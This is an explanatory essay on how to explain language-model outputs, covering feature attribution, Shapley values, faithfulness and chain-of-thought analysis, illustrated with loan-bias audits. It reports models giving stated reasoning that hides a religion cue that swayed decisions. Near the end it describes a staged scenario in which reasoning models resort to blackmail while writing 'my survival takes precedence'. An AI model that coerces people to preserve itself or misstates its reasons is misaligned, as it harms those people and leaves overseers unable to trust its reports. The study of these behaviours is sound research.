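# Which kinds of explanation remain adequate for the outputs of large language models

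## What is being explained, and why reasoning models raise the question

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models to write code and answer customers, and increasingly to advise on decisions about people. The models are opaque because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given prompt led to a given output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of opaque AI systems understandable to people. The field developed by explaining classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Its best-known tools are feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Since about 2024, many language models have written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer.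 Some people conclude that the scores are obsolete and that a model's output should now be explained the way people explain their own decisions, by giving reasons.

### A refused loan

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and compared how each model treated two versions of the same application. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received one pair with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning focused both times on the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's income that goes on debt, but presented the ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's general creditworthiness in the approval. Neither text cited religion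 as a factor.

Over all 2,500 applications, Claude approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. This effect is small but far too consistent to be chance, although any single flipped pair could be an accident of phrasing. Only 12.4% of the responses in flipped cases cited religion as a consideration. The average doesn't show whether religion changed the decision for any particular applicant.

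The refused applicant asks why. That could be a request for any of these:

- *Which facts in the file mattered?* The income, the ratio, the sentence about religion, or something nobody would think to check, such as the file number.
- *What would have changed the answer?* A smaller loan, perhaps, or the same file without the sentence about religion. An applicant who means to reapply needs this one most.
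- *What inference did the model make?* By what steps, if there were steps, did it get from the file to a refusal?
- *Is the refusal justified?* This depends on sound lending standards and on the applicant's real prospects of repaying. A refusal can be right even if the model reached it by a silly route.
- *Who answers for it?* The lender, the model's developer or the employee who accepted the recommendation. No fact about the computation decides between them.

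Different people care about different items on the list. Drawing on years of work with explainable machine learning, Kellogg (2024) observes in *LRMs Are Interpretable* that engineers want to know how to fix a model, lawyers want to know whether there was bias, and users want to know when to trust it. Kellogg doubts that one technique could serve them all.

In American lending the stated reasons also carry legal weight. As *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) points out, credit law there includes duties to communicate the reasons for certain decisions. A mortgage audit shows that the reasons can go wrong separately from the decision. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs from real applications that lenders had turned down. Each application went to four small open models twice, once with the statistics of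 its actual neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The models had to approve or deny and, if they denied, to choose among nine standard reason codes. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Another model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. Yet when it refused both versions of an application, it usually attached more reason codes to the minority-neighbourhood version, so that the same finances came back with a longer list of faults. (The bias here runs against minorities, and in the Claude test it ran in favour of one. The models, the data and the cue all differ.)

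### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product:

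P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Most current models compute these probabilities with an architecture called the transformer, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. For each position in the text, it then calculates how much weight to give the other positions and replaces the numbers at that position with a weighted sum. After many rounds of this and other arithmetic, the model uses the numbers at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. The procedure contains no rule about lending. When the text so far is a loan file followed by the word "Decision", the refusal consists in "deny" being more probable than "approve", or in a random draw selecting it.

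The order of the tokens matters a good deal for explanation. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues asked for the decision on one line and the reason codes on the next. The written codes came after the decision, so they cannot have influenced it, although whatever led to the decision may also have led to the codes.

Reasoning models reverse the order. Developers train them, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model still produces one token at a time, but every token of the chain becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer, so the chain can affect the answer. The chain also reads much like a person thinking aloud. Kellogg gave DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, a child's riddle about flying over a desert in a canoe whose wheels fall off. The chain of thought ran for pages, with an observation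 that canoes have no wheels, attempts at wordplay and metaphor, and a suggestion that the riddle might be a trick, before concluding that the question was nonsense.

A chain of thought on the loan file might weigh the debt-to-income ratio against the credit history for several paragraphs before reaching a verdict. The model may need some of that text, for instance to carry the result of one calculation into the next. But as Arcuschin and colleagues stress, a chain can be necessary to the answer and still leave out information that the model used. The file remains in the input throughout, so the sentence about religion can affect the verdict directly or through the chain, by making the model more likely to describe the ratio as alarming.

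### What explainable AI set out to do

The field took its present name and much of its shape from a funding call by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. According to the call, early AI programs drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their inference steps as the basis for an explanation. Later machine-learning systems performed far better but offered no such trace. DARPA's intended end user was someone like an intelligence analyst who has to decide what to do with an algorithm's recommendation. DARPA chose the classification of events in mixed media and the decisions of a simulated autonomous system as test problems.

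*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), lists the questions such a user would ask. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The others are about when the system succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. These cover much of what the loan applicant might want to know, but none concerns who is responsible.

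The programme's call had also invited models that are understandable by design. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, those became something of an afterthought, and post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside, entered the mainstream. The main example is feature attribution, which suits classifiers because they have a fixed set of inputs and one output. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had each model estimate the probability of repayment from loan records with 21 fields. They then obtained a Shapley value for each field, which is the field's average effect on the estimate over the orders in which the fields could be added. They could do this for language models as well as for a conventional classifier, but only because they had reduced the output to a single number. When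 a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning about an applicant, there is no equally obvious quantity to attribute to the fields.

Language models also upset the arrangement because their output is already in ordinary language and often looks like an explanation. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, warns that an answer does not explain how the model reached it. A chain of thought resembles the old symbolic trace, which is a large part of its appeal. But the trace recorded the operations the program had carried out, whereas a chain of thought is more output from the same opaque process, and researchers have to find out how well it records anything.

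### Faithful, plausible, adequate

A loan officer could put Claude's paragraph about the debt-to-income ratio straight into a letter, but the paragraph may not accurately describe how Claude reached its answer. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, the degree to which it convinces its reader, from its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually produced the output. The usual reference for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which includes a warning about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

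Claude's paragraph is plausible, but it is unfaithful as an explanation of why this version failed and its twin passed, because the ratio was the same in both. It may still be partly faithful, since high debt may well have counted against the applicant in both versions. Herrera distinguishes a further property, truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts outside the model. The paragraph can report the applicant's ratio correctly and still mislead readers about how the ratio affected the decision.

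An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and computed attribution scores for individual tokens. In the scores for the American data, the loan's identification number had a strong influence on most decisions. If the scores are right, they faithfully identify which facts mattered. No loan officer would find the number a plausible ground for refusal, and it doesn't justify one, but its influence gives the lender a reason to stop using the model.

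The scores may be wrong, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. AlMarri and colleagues encountered this difficulty with Gemma-2-9B. The model's answer to a general question gave the debt-to-income ratio a negative effect on repayment, but its Shapley values indicated the opposite effect for borrowers with high ratios. The researchers judge the model's own account against the scores and treat the mismatch as a warning about that account. That seems sensible for an auditor, but the scores were estimated from a sample of 250 loans, and the model was asked about the ratio in general, not about how it used the ratio for those loans.

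An adequate explanation answers the question asked, accurately enough for its intended use. Adequacy therefore depends on the question, while faithfulness alone does not. If the applicant asks whether religion played a part, Claude's paragraph is inadequate however well it reads. A regulator who suspects the same of the whole system gets an adequate answer from the 2,500 paired files, though they contain no account of the model's reasoning. A complete printout of the model's internal arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but useless to both the applicant and the regulator. A customer who only wants to understand why lenders worry about debt could learn it from Claude's paragraph, because that question is about lending, not Claude. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) similarly argues that how faithful and how plausible an explanation needs to be depends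 on the application, and that a doctor who acts on a model's diagnosis needs a highly faithful one.

### The argument against attribution

The case for leaving attribution behind turns on two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation says what made the output happen and what would have changed it: take out the sentence about religion and the refusal becomes an approval. A reason explanation shows what spoke for an action from the point of view of the one who acted: the applicant already owed too much. Put in steps, the argument runs:

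1. Large language models, and reasoning models above all, now reason as people do.
2. The right way to explain anything that reasons as people do is by its reasons.
3. Attribution scores give no reasons.
4. So attribution is no longer an adequate way to explain a language model's output.

The conclusion follows only if step 2 means "by its reasons *and by nothing else*." On a weaker reading, reasons are one good explanation among others, and the scores can still be another.

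Kellogg (2023), in *LLMs are Interpretable*, comes close to asserting steps 2 to 4. Kellogg calls explainable AI a dead end because attribution identifies which inputs caused an output, which is not how most people think, and recommends questioning a language model much as one would question another person. Kellogg had watched experienced nurses lose trust in accurate predictions because the explanation left out something they considered important. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) separately objects that the standard attribution tools require too much computation to run on models with billions of parameters, an objection that does not depend on any of the premises about reasoning.

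Critics object to different parts of the argument. Enterprise AI World's *LLMs Do Not Reason Like Humans, But They Can Deliver Reasoning-Like Performance* rejects step 1. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes the most common form of step 2, which takes the model's stated reasoning as its reasons, because that text often differs from the process that produced the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, also reject step 2, because they look for the explanation in those computations, regardless of what the model writes. Afroogh and colleagues reject it too, but would have experts verify a model's outputs instead of explaining them to users. Anyone who thinks a lender's reasons are just the main factors behind its decision rejects step 3. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* leans that way, since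 it keeps attribution as the primary source of accountability and leaves language models to put the rankings into words. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* rejects the conclusion, arguing that a language model is still a classifier that chooses among next tokens, so attribution methods can still be applied to its choices.

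## Feature attribution: how it works on language models and the case for keeping it

Mindful Modeler, a newsletter by the statistician Christoph Molnar, gives a small example of attributing a language model's choice of next token to its input. The input is the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which the model reads as eight tokens, and the most probable continuation is "No", at about 36%. Anyone who can see that probability can switch the question's tokens on and off in different combinations, record how the probability changes, and divide the change among the eight tokens. The procedure doesn't depend on how the model gets from the question to the answer. Molnar's subtitle, "SHAP Isn't Dead", refers to the best-known method for doing this with Shapley values.

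### Gradients, removal and Shapley values

Gradient methods use the model's own arithmetic. Calculus gives the rate at which the output would change if one of the numbers that stand for a token moved a little. Tokens with high rates get high scores. A rate of change describes only tiny movements, though, so a popular refinement called Integrated Gradients averages the rates along a straight line from a neutral baseline input b to the actual input x. For one number xⱼ in the input and an output f, the score is

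IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

Gradients take little compute, but they require access to the model's weights. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, add that noise can accumulate when a method has to compute gradients at every step of a long generated text. Reading off the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts when the model combines them, takes even less compute, but Huang and Chan warn that these weights do not always match what the output depended on.

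Removal methods need only the ability to run the model. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one part of the input, reruns the model and records the change in output. Others alter many parts at once and fit a simple formula to the results. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) generate many slightly edited versions of a prompt and measure how far each edit shifts the output, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They then fit a weighted linear model to these shifts and display the result as a heatmap over the prompt's words. They tested the method on models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, but it uses only prompts and outputs, so it isn't limited to those models.

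Both approaches leave it unclear how to share out an effect that several parts produce together. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles this by averaging. Let N be the set of n input parts, and let v(S) be the number that describes the output when only the parts in S are present. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

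The first bracket is the share of all n! possible orderings in which exactly the members of group S come before part i. The second is what i adds to S. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists the properties that make the value attractive. The scores add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one. Parts that contribute identically get identical scores, and a part that never changes anything gets zero.

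### From a prompt to a set of scores

A loan record with 21 fields is already divided into parts, but someone has to choose the units for a prompt, and tokens are often a poor choice. Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* that developers do not reason one token at a time. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, divides a programming request into pieces such as the task description or the rule about upper and lower case, and divides source code by grammatical structure. It then runs the model with various pieces missing, compares each new output with the original, and computes approximate Shapley values from the similarities.

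The comparison requires a single number to represent the output. For a one-word answer, this can be the word's probability. For a longer text, one option is to keep the original output fixed and calculate the probability the model assigns it after each change to the prompt. Another is to have the model write a new output each time and measure its similarity to the original. Naudot and colleagues do this for diagnoses from lists of symptoms, and Vitale and colleagues use one similarity measure for code and another for prose.

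The choice matters more than it may seem. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the web sources behind a generated answer, describes two answers that human readers would consider equivalent but that a language model judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. If removing a source only changed one wording to the other, that source would appear to matter a great deal. To avoid this, *MaxShapley* breaks the displayed answer into key points, has the judge score how well each source supports each point, and computes everything else deterministically.

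Attribution scores also depend on how a unit is switched off. Deleting it can leave a garbled sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's response to that sentence may reveal little about how it treats the original. Molnar suggests replacing the unit instead, for example swapping "Palm Coast" for another place name, and notes that this changes the interpretation. The score then measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than another place, instead of the effect of naming any place at all. In the loan file, deleting the sentence about religion tests for one kind of bias, and replacing it with a sentence about another religion tests for a different kind.

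### Two premises and a conclusion

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income" and "This applicant's debts come to 45% of income", and asks whether the lender will refuse. With neither sentence or only one, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, because one sentence alone isn't enough to answer the question. With both, the probability is 1.0.

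The two premises, the rule and the fact about the applicant, can be added in either order. The first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5, so each premise averages (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

A model that makes no inference and only adds up cues also gives each cue a score of 0.25, because a late payment and a recent change of job each raise the probability of refusal by 0.25, whichever comes first. The scores are the same for a model in which either cue is enough. The first cue then adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each cue averages 0.25 across the two orders.

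| What the model does | Neither part | One part | Both parts | Shapley score of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds two cues | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Needs either part | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The Shapley scores don't show whether the model drew an inference from the two cues together or added their separate effects, but the interaction term does. This term, v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Leave-one-out also separates the three rows here, but its scores need not add up to the total change, which is 0.5 in every row. They total 1.0 in the first row and zero in the last, as if neither cue had mattered. Naudot and colleagues use a two-part example like the first row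 to show that leave-one-out counts a joint effect twice.

A positive interaction rules out a simple sum of the two sentences' separate effects, which a list of one-part scores can't do. It doesn't prove that the model drew an inference, since a memorised response to the two sentences together would produce the same 0.5.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the standard methods assign positive scores to "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive by itself. Interactions are hard to measure directly because the number of combinations of up to d parts, in an input of n parts, grows roughly as nᵈ. Earlier tools could handle about 20 parts. Because only a few combinations usually matter, *SPEX* can use error-correcting codes to choose which parts to delete and find those few without an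 exhaustive search, which lets it handle about 1,000 parts. On long inputs, it predicted the model's behaviour under random deletions up to 20% better than methods that give each part one score. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs less computation, presents finding the combinations that matter as preparation for mechanistic work on how the model computes with them.

### Why the question survives

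Defenders of attribution mainly argue that it shows what an output depended on, which we can want to know however the system reasons. Even if language models reasoned exactly as people do, the refused applicant could still ask whether the sentence about religion made a difference. Researchers ask the same about human employers when they send out pairs of applications that differ only in the name, and the fact that employers have reasons doesn't make the method obsolete. The 2,500 paired loan files were a removal test of this kind, and they exposed a dependence on religion that the written reasoning seldom mentioned.

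This defeats the strong version of the argument against attribution, which holds that only reasons can properly explain anything that reasons. It doesn't show that any particular set of scores is accurate, and the defenders of attribution are fairly modest about that. Naudot and colleagues call attribution methods approximations that cannot capture everything about the setting in which people use a model. Molnar says the methods are feasible for language models but can get expensive and a bit tricky.

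FeatureSHAP shows how a developer might use the scores. If a requirement in a request scores close to zero, the model may have ignored it, or the requirement may have been superfluous because the model would have satisfied it anyway. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the developer should check whether the code meets that requirement. To test the tool, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant passages into prompts for four models, after making sure that the insertions left the output unchanged. FeatureSHAP gave the passages negligible scores, lower than those from token-by-token scoring or from a language model asked to judge importance. The test is undemanding, because removing such a passage changes nothing and any removal method should therefore score it low. A passage that matters only in combination with another would be harder to score correctly.

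### Cost and randomness

The simplest computational objection to attribution is that an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the prompt's parts, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n parts. Ten parts take 1,024 runs, twenty take about a million, and a 200-token prompt takes more than anyone could ever carry out.

The usual ways to reduce the computation are to use fewer parts or fewer subsets. Grouping 200 tokens into eight features reduces 2²⁰⁰ subsets to 256. Randomly sampling subsets reduces the number further, although Molnar still expects at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. Naudot and colleagues also try a sliding window, which varies only a few neighbouring parts at a time and leaves the others in place. With ten symptoms and a window of three, this takes at most 64 runs.

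They demonstrate with four parts, a, b, c and d, that using a window can give different scores to parts that should score the same. The output is worth 1 if only a and b or only b and c are present, 2 if all four are present, and 0 otherwise. Parts a and c therefore have identical roles, but with a window of two, a gets ½ and c gets ¼, because a falls into one window and c into two.

A separate problem is that models usually draw their tokens at random, so the same subset of the prompt can yield different texts on different runs. The scores then may not add up as they should. Naudot and colleagues can restore the sum by storing the first output for each subset and reusing it, but they admit that this may make the model seem steadier to users than it is. Calculating the probability of a fixed text avoids the problem because it involves no random draw, but not every company reveals the probabilities.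 According to Molnar, some closed models return none, and others return only those of the top few tokens.

For models whose weights are available, computation is much less of an obstacle than it was. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) presents FlashTrace, a method more than 130 times as fast as earlier ones on long texts. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores every token of a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass. The amount of computation is now an objection mainly to exact Shapley values and to attribution on closed models, so it is no longer a good reason to give up on attribution altogether.

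### Rankings that change

Readers of an attribution usually look at which part ranks highest, but the ranking can be fragile. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examines Shapley estimates for text classifiers and finds that two sets of scores can be numerically very close and still rank the words differently. This gets worse as the text gets longer. The paper's explanation is that a single word or phrase can have a large effect on the label, so an estimate from random subsets depends on whether those subsets happen to include it.

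*Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial language, found that ranks were very stable where the average scores were far apart and changed only where the scores were close. If two sentences matter about equally, it does little harm if their order changes between runs, provided that the report doesn't present the order as a finding. But a notice that must name a principal reason for refusal does present the order as a finding.

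Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that part of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. Retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can change which one it relies on. Any ranking of the two must then either change between models or be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two unranked. They checked the proof by computer, and they recommend averaging over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

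Their evidence comes mostly from tabular data and small models that are easy to retrain. Training a large language model 25 times to explain one refused loan is impractical. Someone who asks about one fixed model also doesn't need the ranking to hold for retrained versions of it. The result becomes relevant when the lender moves to a new version of the model, because the decision on an application may stay the same while the top-ranked reason changes, and both rankings may be correct.

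Comparisons between attribution methods have a related weakness. A common test masks words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and measures how much the output changes. Huang and Chan found that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words in the text, so it can look better without having identified the important words. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. When the corrected test measured whether the top-scoring words were enough to preserve the output, no method was best in every case. It is therefore worth checking how a benchmark was scored before relying on a single method because it won.

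### The impossibility theorems

The most serious theoretical objection comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). Its main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. It is linear if, when the features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get alone.

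The authors imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to a feature in the neighbourhood of the actual input, for instance whether more income would raise or lower the chance of approval. The user sees only the attribution. The specificity of the user's test is how reliably it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model. Then, for a sufficiently flexible class of models,

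specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin achieves that much.

Suppose the probability of approval depends only on income, and is 0.4 at a baseline of $30,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's $50,000. Completeness requires income's score to be the difference, +0.2. In one model, the probability might peak at $45,000 and be falling at $50,000, so a small raise would hurt the applicant's chances. In another, it might still be rising at $50,000. Income gets the same score in both models because the score measures the change from the baseline, so it doesn't show how earning another $1,000 would affect the probability, which is what the applicant wanted to know.

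Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether attribution methods fail on real models as badly as the theorem allows. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and determined the right answers by changing one feature at a time and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did considerably better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

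The theorem assumes a feature that can vary over a range, and according to the paper, the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A sentence in a prompt has only two values, present or absent, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The table above shows that a similar failure still occurs. If all you know is that the total change is 0.5 and each part scores 0.25, then deleting one part might leave the probability at 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0.

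The paper's remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model on the cases that decide it. This can take many runs. In one example, with ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, the question is whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. A loan applicant's question is generally narrower. To find out whether a smaller loan would have been approved, the lender can enter a smaller amount in the file and run the model again, several times if its output varies. The result is still a causal explanation, because it comes from changing an input and observing the output. The theorems count against inferring such answers from a summary score.

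### Keeping the reasoning or regenerating it

A reasoning model writes a long text between the prompt and the answer, so "remove the sentence and rerun" can mean two things. One can delete the sentence about religion, keep the original chain of thought, and calculate how probable the verdict still is, or one can delete the sentence and let the model write a new chain.

The results can differ greatly. A model might refuse an application 60 times out of 100 with the sentence in the file and 40 times without it. Suppose that in one of these refusals, the chain of thought calls the applicant's debts insurmountable. If we delete the sentence but keep that chain of thought, the refusal may remain almost certain, because the chain of thought already leads to it. Any influence the sentence had came from making that chain of thought more likely.

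In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show that a hint can still influence a model's answer through the chain of thought after the hint is removed from the prompt. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each picked a chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted the opening sentences of the chain under the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A test that deleted the hint but kept the full chain would have missed most of the hint's influence.

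Liang and colleagues keep the text fixed and still pick up this influence by scoring the whole response, including the reasoning. For a prompt x and a stored response y, they compute F(x; y) = log P(y | x), the log probability of the response given the prompt, once with the original prompt and once with neutral markers in place of the tokens under study. They divide the difference among those tokens, with positive scores for tokens that supported the response and negative scores for tokens that opposed it. When two quantities inside the network change together, the method splits their joint effect equally, much as the Shapley value does with the two premises, and it has the same limitation.

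They compared it with six other methods on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples, deleting the top-ranked tokens first and recording how the probability of the response fell. Their method was best on ten of the thirteen tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.23, where lower is better, against 0.35 for the next-best method. But F concerns only this particular wording of the response. Without the sentence about religion, the model might word its reasoning differently but still refuse. The score would then show a large effect on the response even though the decision had not changed.

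Other methods trace influence step by step. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that the usual scores relate each generated token directly to the prompt and ignore influence that passes through the text in between. They build a graph of how strongly each piece of text depends on every earlier piece, then combine the influence along all paths. Suppose 5% of the verdict's support comes directly from the sentence about religion and 80% from a remark about debt, and 30% of the remark's support comes from that same sentence. The sentence then accounts for 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.29, or 29%, of the verdict's support. In their tests, such graphs made attributions up to 40% more faithful on average. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* found that tracing influence back even one step helps, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026)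 applies the same idea to models that reason about images.

None of these methods shows what the model would have decided if it had started again. Finding that out requires regenerating the output, which is the relevant test for an applicant who suspects discrimination. A developer who wants to know what in the file led to an odd remark halfway through a particular chain should instead keep the text as it is.

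### Which steps of the reasoning mattered

Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the steps of a chain of thought as features, which raises the same ambiguity again. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single given chain. The method removes each sentence of the prompt and the chain in turn and recalculates the probability of every later sentence. One pass through the model covers all the later sentences, so the method needs only as many passes as there are sentences.

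Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, regenerate. They took 20 chains of thought on ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 14 billion parameters. At each sentence they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after, and kept those continuations of the first kind that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of a sentence is then the distance between two distributions of final answers:

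importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer with a different sentence in place of Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer with Sᵢ) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions are the same. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt and turn back matter more than sentences that calculate.

An older measure, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranks calculations highest instead. Both results make sense. A calculation changes what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but the model would often have done that calculation anyway because of its earlier plan. Which sentence "mattered most" therefore depends on whether one means its effect on an immediate answer or on the answer the model eventually reaches. The finding comes from ten problems that the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so it may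 not hold for easy questions or for loan files. The newer method also needs a lot of computation. A chain of 144 sentences takes over 14,000 continuations, most of them long, while the method of Wei and colleagues would need about 150 passes that generate no text.

Models also tend to bring back a thought that someone has removed. Macar and colleagues therefore repeat the removal until the idea stays away for the rest of the chain, count the attempts, and only then measure the effect on the outcome. They applied this method to a staged scenario in which reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. In all four models, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, and removing them completely barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. Sentences that laid out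 the plan had a larger effect. With the simpler measure, which allows a removed idea to return later, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

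## The case for using the model's own stated reasoning instead

Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant a list of attribution scores, with the debt-to-income ratio at the top. The applicant will probably ask something further, such as why the ratio counted for so much when the loan is small. The list doesn't contain the answer, but a language model can at least try to give one. People who want to replace attribution with stated reasoning start from this difference. The strongest version of their view is that anyone who wants to know why a system did something should ask it, if it can say. They argue that people explain things to each other in sentences and follow-up answers, that an inference needs a sentence to express it, and that a reasoning model's written steps help produce its answer.

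### How people explain things to each other

Much of this thinking goes back to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and a statistical regularity doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. They also explain things in conversation, adjusting what they say to what the listener seems to know.

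An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to know why a neighbour on the same income was approved. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, argues that this kind of question is often easier to answer than an open one, because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ. Attribution scores also involve a comparison, but with a baseline that the applicant didn't choose and may never hear about. Miller says that displaying the causes of a decision doesn't necessarily explain it, since a layperson still has to turn the display into an explanation.

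Kellogg draws a more radical conclusion from Miller and calls language models the answer to explainable AI, while admitting that they need to improve a lot. He compares questioning a model to questioning an eight-year-old who says she has cleaned her room. You ask for details, rephrase the question, and stop believing her if the answers shift. This catches inconsistent answers, but it would do less well with a model that cites the debt-to-income ratio every time. Singh, Inala and colleagues are more cautious in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). They value being able to ask "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and get an immediate reply, but list hallucinated (incorrect or baseless) explanations as the main challenge.

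Some evidence suggests that professionals want explanations to be conversational. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used attribution methods. The policy researchers used them on financial decisions such as loan approvals. All but one of the 26 disliked being unable to converse with the explanations, and many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague. But 24 also disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction. Their wish to question the attribution scores did not mean they wanted to get rid of them.

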